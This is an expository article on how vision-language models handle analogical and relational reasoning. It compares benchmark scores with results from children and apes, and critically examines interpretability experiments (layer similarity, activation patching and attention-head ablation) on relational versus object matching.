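A test that uses photographs may still have objects that are hard to recognize or relations that are easy to work out. *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,646 five-option questions about everyday images, 568 of them classed as analogical. Only one of its three analogical tasks has the form A:B::C:D. That task uses pictures of animals. In one example, a shark is paired with an oyster, and the correct match for a bear is a caterpillar. The other two tasks, choosing a product that suits someone's taste and choosing another painting by the same artist, are closer to judgments of similarity.

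| Solver | Analogical | Spatial | All seven kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 17.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.8% | 25.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 11.4% | 44.8% |
| People, on a smaller set | 57.7% | 79.8% | 72.3% |

Analogy was one of the models' strongest areas, and they appear to have outscored people on it. But people answered questions from a set with only 30 analogy items, on which GPT-5 scored 66.7% and Gemini 80.0%. Recognizing a painter's style also takes knowledge that many people lack. The paper pools the three tasks, so it gives no separate score for the animal analogies.

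One of Gemini's mistakes shows a difficulty specific to photographs. Given a wolf, mice and a bald eagle, it should have chosen the pigeons as the eagle's prey. Instead it chose a picture of a bear holding a fish, reasoning that eagles mainly eat fish. Li, Huang and colleagues class this as a perceptual error, but Gemini had described both the bear and the fish correctly. Its mistake was about which of them counted as D, a question that would not arise with a picture of a single animal.

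### The same concept, drawn and photographed

The closest thing to a fair comparison uses Bongard problems. Each shows six images that share a concept and six that lack it, and the solver has to state the difference. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, took concepts from the original drawn problems, such as a triangle above a circle, and found or made photographs that show them. They also used two existing sets of photographs with everyday concepts, such as swinging a tennis racket. These are the scores when models described each image separately before answering:

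| Model | Drawings | Photographs of concepts from the drawings | Photographs of people using objects | Photographs of other everyday concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 13% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15% | 8% | 45% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 40% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 44% | 53% |

The second column shows that the models did much better in the last two columns than on the drawings because of the concepts, not because the images were photographs. When photographs had to show the drawings' abstract concepts, the advantage disappeared. Three of the four models did somewhat worse than on the drawings, though the individual differences are uncertain with 60 photographic problems and 100 drawn ones. People solved 65% of these photographic problems, so most concepts were still recognizable. The match isn't exact, because the 60 problems don't cover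 all 100 drawn ones and nobody measured how people did on the drawings.

Irrelevant detail may account for part of the difficulty. In an easier task, where models only had to assign new images to the correct side, Phi-3.5-Vision solved 15 more problems after the researchers removed the colour from the images. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) extends the approach to 5,400 problems with generated images. Models again recognized coarse concepts but struggled with fine ones.

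The 2026 GEB-BENCH results fit this. Realistic scenes were much harder than bare diagrams of the same motifs for some models, and slightly harder for GPT-5.5. So when the pattern is the same, realistic images are about as hard as drawings or harder.

No A:B::C:D test seems to have compared drawings and photographs using the same relations. Małkiński and colleagues propose comparing Hill and colleagues' drawn panels with the photographs in VASR, but applying XOR to line colours and replacing a man with a monkey are different relations. If a model did better on one test, either the images or the relations could be the cause. VisAnalog is a better starting point because a program rotates, flips and recolours its photographs, and could do the same to line drawings. The questions could ask about details that are equally easy to see in both.

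## Choosing by relation or by object, and what happens inside the model

A solver can see every object in a picture correctly and still choose by the objects instead of by how they relate. Psychologists study this choice with relational match-to-sample, a task that Premack introduced in 1983. In its classic form, the solver sees a pair of identical shapes (AA) and decides whether it goes with another identical pair (XX) or with a pair of different shapes (YZ). Each letter here stands for a shape, not for an image in an analogy. X looks nothing like A, so AA and XX share only the relation "same".

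Young children find choosing by relation hard. In *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, Christie and Gentner (2014) found that two-year-olds chose the matching pair 55% of the time, three-year-olds 56% and four-year-olds 65%. Only the four-year-olds did reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Practice with feedback made no difference, but three-year-olds reached 69% after learning to label other pairs "same" or "different".

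Later studies disagree about four-year-olds. In *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that these children passed without any training, and that those who used relational words to explain their choices did better. The same paper reports that Kroupin and Carey (2022) found children of about that age scoring below chance. Kroupin and Carey ask whether such failures come from what children have learned so far rather than from a lack of capacity.

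In another version of the task, one option shares objects with the sample, which can draw the solver away from the relational match. Christie and Gentner (2010), in *Where Hypotheses Come From*, showed three- and four-year-olds a picture such as a black cat above a white cat, called it a "jiggy", and asked them to choose another jiggy. The relational match was a black bird above a white bird, and the object match reused an animal from the sample in a different arrangement. Children who saw one sample chose the relational match only 14% of the time. Those who saw two samples side by side and were invited to compare them chose it 60% of the time. Those who saw the same two samples one after the other chose it 13% of the time, so the second sample helped only when children could compare it with the first.

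Gentner and Rattermann (1991) describe a relational shift, in which children first attend to shared objects and later to shared relations. This shift is less universal than it once seemed. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which either a particular block or the relation between two blocks could explain why a toy played music. Three-year-olds in the United States tend to favour the object and those in China the relation, while Korean three-year-olds chose the relation 53% of the time. Adults in all three countries show no clear preference.

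### Small, large, small

Minegishi and colleagues gave the second version of the task to vision-language models in 2026. The following item is modelled on their main example. In the pattern columns, a repeated letter means a repeated colour or size.

| Image | What it shows | Colour pattern | Size pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Blue circles: small, large, small | AAA | ABA |
| Sample 2 | Red triangles: small, large, small | AAA | ABA |
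| Relational match | Green squares: small, large, small | AAA | ABA |
| Object match | Small red triangle, small blue circle, large red triangle | ABA | AAB |

The model reads that both samples are a "XXX" and has to say whether Image A or Image B is also a XXX.

With three colours and three sizes, a row of three objects can have 27 colour sequences and 27 size sequences, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 problems. The researchers ran each problem twice, once with the options in each order, so a model that always answers "A" gets exactly 50%.

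The resulting percentage measures preference rather than accuracy, because the name could also reasonably apply to a picture made of blue circles and red triangles. It arguably fits the relational match better, since the samples share a pattern but no objects, but a low percentage still doesn't mean the same thing as a wrong answer on KiVA. A model at 30% is choosing by objects fairly consistently, whereas one at 50% may be guessing or always answering with the same letter.

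### Which models choose the relation

The table shows the percentage of relational choices when models answered immediately and when they first reasoned in words, following the instruction "Let's think step by step".

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
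| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |

Larger models generally choose by relation more often, but the trend is not steady. The smallest InternVL3 model has no preference, the 8B model chooses by object, and the 38B model always chooses by relation. Written reasoning helped most in models that had favoured objects, made no difference to the smallest models, and slightly lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score. In the paper's only printed example of written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 describes each sample, notes that both consist of three identical shapes in a row, and then looks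 for the option that fits.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relational match on 42.5% of problems overall, but its rate varied widely with the type of pattern. It chose the relational match 99% of the time when only the sizes formed a pattern and 63% when only the colours did. These figures imply a rate of only about a third on the problems with patterns in both, which make up 576 of the 729. On a test that used size alone, it would have ranked with the best models.

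Models also chose by relation more often when each row had more objects. Between two objects and 20, the rate of relational choices rose from 10% to 83% for InternVL3-14B and from 53% to 80% for Gemma-4-E4B. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 48% with two objects to 23% with three, then rose to 67% with 20. In a long row, ABA becomes one value at both ends and another everywhere between them, which makes the pattern easy to see.

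Random variation in colour and size had the opposite effect. Under the strongest noise, Gemma-4-E4B fell from about 75% to 50%, while Gemma-4-26B fell only from about 100% to 92%. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that small visual changes weaken relational choices even when every object keeps its category. This is convincing for size, because the three sizes are far enough apart to stay distinct, but doubtful for colour. In the paper's examples, a "green" object turns nearly yellow at the highest setting, and a solver who no longer sees two objects as the same colour is right to see a different pattern.

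### Could a model get 100% without the pattern?

The samples and the relational match each contain a single shape, while the object match mixes shapes. A model could therefore choose the relational match because it is uniform. The researchers rebuilt the object match with one shape and repeated the test on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-26B. No score moved by more than two points, so the models' scores didn't depend on that cue.

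Solvers can still use another cue, because the relational match is always the only option with a shape that the samples lack. After a row of circles and a row of triangles, a solver who expects another new shape will choose the squares without looking at their sizes. The classic task blocks this strategy because both of its options contain new shapes. Adding to each item a third option with new objects and the wrong pattern would combine the strengths of the two designs.

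A test in which the samples share only the number of objects gives some evidence that the strongest models don't rely on novelty. If the samples show three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match might be three green circles and the object match five red squares. A model that always picked the new shape would again choose the relational match 100% of the time, but GPT-5.4 chose it 82.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.0%. Gemma-4-26B dropped to 57.0%, from nearly 100% on colour and size. Its preference for relations evidently depends on the relation, or on how well it can count.

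Minegishi and colleagues liken the overall trend to the relational shift in children. The resemblance is loose, because the trend compares models of different sizes rather than following one learner over time, and because adults in the study by Carstensen and colleagues did not end up preferring relations. Minegishi and colleagues also group apes with young children as tending to choose by object. In *Sensitivity to Relational Similarity and Object Similarity in Apes and Children*, Christie, Gentner and colleagues found nearly the reverse. When identical-looking containers indicated one hiding place and their positions indicated another, three-year-olds followed the containers, while chimpanzees and bonobos did not. The models also always saw two samples, so nobody knows whether a second one matters to them as much as it did to the children.

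### Comparing the images layer by layer

To see how the choice arises, Minegishi and colleagues looked inside the open models. These models process their input in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every piece of text or image. At each layer, the researchers took the list for the last piece of each of the four images and measured the cosine similarity of all six pairs of lists.

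They then compared the six similarities with two ideal patterns. In the relational pattern, the relational match is similar to both samples and all other pairs are dissimilar. In the object pattern, the object match takes its place. Here are two made-up layers:

| Pair | Relational ideal | Object ideal | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and Sample 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
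| Sample 1 and relational match | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sample 2 and relational match | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sample 1 and object match | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sample 2 and object match | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Relational match and object match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A layer's relational score is the correlation of its column with the relational ideal, and its object score is the correlation with the object ideal. The early layer has a relational score of −0.61 and an object score of 0.96, and the late layer has a relational score of 0.96 and an object score of −0.61. The correlation depends on how similar the pairs are relative to each other, not on how similar the images are overall. The two ideals correlate at −0.5, so a layer that fits one well tends to get a negative score on the other.

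In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had no preference in its answers, the object score was high at every layer and the relational score was negative. In the 4B and 9B models, the object score was higher at first, and the relational score overtook it about 45% and 30% of the way through the layers, respectively. Even in larger models that choose by relation, resemblance between objects therefore dominates the early layers before relations do.

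The link with behaviour is weaker than this suggests. Adding objects widened the gap between the two scores in most models, as expected if the gap drives the choice. But the correlation was only 0.15 in InternVL3-14B, the model whose choices had changed the most. These scores, like the clusters in Hill and colleagues' recurrent network, also can't show that the model's answer depends on them.

### Swapping the output of one attention head

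The researchers used activation patching to test for an effect on the answer. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from one part of the input to another. Patching takes the output of a single head in one run of the model and inserts it into another run. A change in the answer shows that the head's output affects it.

The procedure has four steps:

- Run the model with the relational match as Image A.
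- Run it again with the relational match as Image B, and record what one head produces at the point where the model is about to answer.
- Repeat the first run with that recorded output in place of the head's own.
- Measure the change in the model's score for "A" minus its score for "B".

A drop means that the head normally supports the relational answer. A rise, on the researchers' reading, means that it supports the object match.

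In Gemma-4-26B, most heads had almost no effect. The strongest relational head, in layer 28 of 30, lowered the logit difference between "A" and "B" by 1.02, which cuts the odds of "A" against "B" by a factor of about 2.8. The strongest object head was in layer 12. In Gemma-4-31B, one late head had an effect of 11.7, enough to cut the odds by a factor of more than 100,000. Five other models had weaker relational heads, all in the second half of the network. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that two circuits compete, an early one for objects and a late one for relations.

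### The relation or the letter?

Patching can only reveal a head whose output differs between the two runs, so it matters what the runs have in common.

| | First run | Second run | Differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Small-large-small | Small-large-small | No |
| Relation they share | ABA in size | ABA in size | No |
| Place of the relational match | A | B | Yes |
| Place of the object match | B | A | Yes |
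| Answer of a model that goes by relation | A | B | Yes |

The relation is the same in both runs, so a head that computed "small-large-small" from the samples would produce much the same output each time, and patching it would change nothing. The method is sensitive to where the relational match is and which letter the model is about to output. It therefore finds heads that carry the result of the comparison, which may not be the heads that perform it.

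Heads that deal only with letters exist in language models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found them in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, when it answered multiple-choice questions. These "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output, after other parts of the model have determined which option is right. The researchers also found components that consistently worked against the correct answer, and suggest that later parts of the model may reduce overconfident scores. A head that did this would look like an object head in Gemma, because it would lower the score of whichever answer the model was about to give.

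Results from InternVL3-8B, one of the extra models, are some evidence against an explanation based on letters alone. The model usually chose the object match, so a head that only copied its final answer should mostly have supported that option. Its strongest relational head instead favored the relational match, though the effect was small and was measured on 30 problems.

Looking at where a head attends would help settle the matter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) separates heads that attend to an option's content from those that attend to its letter. Minegishi and colleagues don't report this for their relational heads.

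### What disabling the heads adds

The researchers also set the output of the strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero and gave the model 30 problems in both orders.

| Heads disabled | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100.0% |
| The three strongest | 50.0% | 100.0% |

This suggests that direct answers depend on these heads, although the paper gives no result for disabling three random heads on the same problems. It doesn't show that the heads compute the relation. If a relational circuit and an object circuit were competing, disabling the relational one should make the model choose the object match, and its relational choices should fall well below 50%. They fell to exactly 50%, as would be expected if the model had lost track of which option is which or always gave the same letter. A weak object circuit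 in this model could also produce that figure.

The last column rules out the simplest version of the letter explanation, since the damaged model could still write the correct letter after reasoning. But it may already have stated in its reasoning which image fits, and copying a letter from text differs from choosing between two images. The result also shows that the damaged model could still recognise the sizes and colours and find the pattern they formed. Minegishi and colleagues describe this as a separate route through language. It is unknown how that route works or how much the larger models use it when they answer immediately.

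The most useful addition is the test on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each answer is a whole grid, so disabling a head that only handled the letters A and B should not affect it. The researchers disabled the same three heads in Gemma-4-26B on 66 puzzles, and the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-31B on 80. In both models, this reduced the share of correct cells more than disabling three random heads did.

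These heads therefore matter beyond the original task, but their role need not be relational. Most heads have almost no effect, so disabling three random ones is a weak comparison. A late head with a strong influence on the output might be important for nearly any task. A stricter comparison would disable heads that matter just as much for a task without relations, such as copying a grid. The paper also describes a condition with the three object heads disabled but gives no result for it. A grid of the wrong dimensions counts as zero correct cells, so damage to the model's ability to format its answer would also lower the score.

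A better patching test would change the relation and keep the options in place. Suppose Image A shows green squares in the order small, large, small, and Image B shows them in the order small, small, large. The samples follow Image A's pattern in one run and Image B's in the other. The researchers could then swap a head's output between runs at the samples, which the model processes before either option. Nothing at that point can depend on the answer's position, so any effect must come from the samples. Assouel and colleagues used a design of this kind to find heads that locate an object, patching at the word for the object's colour, before the model had to answer.

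### An earlier finding of two stages

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) had already changed a relation directly in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They trained CLIP, DINOv2 and other vision transformers to judge whether two coloured shapes were the same. In a harder task, which they also call relational match-to-sample, an image contained two pairs, and the network had to judge whether both pairs showed the same relation. The CLIP and DINOv2 networks scored at least 97% on new images in both tasks.

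In the CLIP network, the patches of an object attended mainly to one another in the early layers, most strongly in layer 3. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked around layer 5 or 6, and attention between the two pairs came later. Lepori and colleagues call the early, within-object stage perceptual and the later stage relational.

They then tested each stage by editing the network's internal state. In the first few layers, they could replace the representation of an object's colour without disturbing that of its shape, and the network's output changed accordingly. From layer 5 onwards this no longer worked. For the relational stage, they found a direction that represented "different" and added it to the representation of a pair of identical objects. At layer 5, this made the network classify the pair as different, although the image was unchanged. Adding "same" to a pair that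 was already the same had little effect, as expected.

This comes much closer to isolating a relation than swapping the order of two options does. It also shows why a similarity score for each layer isn't enough. A simple classifier could read "same" or "different" almost perfectly from every layer after the fifth, but changing that information in the later layers no longer reliably changed the model's answer.

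Both papers report that models process objects first and relations later, but they are very unlikely to have found the same mechanism. Lepori and colleagues studied image networks that they had trained for the task, while Minegishi and colleagues studied the text-producing part of a vision-language model without any extra training. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched every attention head in three vision-language models to see which ones affected answers about spatial relations. It found a few, all in the middle and late layers of the language part and none in the vision part. The networks in Lepori and colleagues' 2024 study also did not have to resist a tempting object match, because the relation was always "same" or "different". Their comparison worked only for some kinds of object. It still worked when the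 researchers replaced colours or shapes with sums of familiar ones, but failed with random values.

The two stages don't appear automatically either. A network trained from scratch showed no clear division and scored 76.5% on the simpler task. Rewarding it during training for keeping colour and shape separate raised this to 94.6%, and rewarding it for attending within objects first and between them later raised it to 93.9%. On the harder task, the network reached only 54.4% with the reward for separating colour and shape, and stayed at chance with the reward for attention order. With both rewards it scored 94.1%, which fell to 77.4% when the colours and shapes appeared in new combinations.
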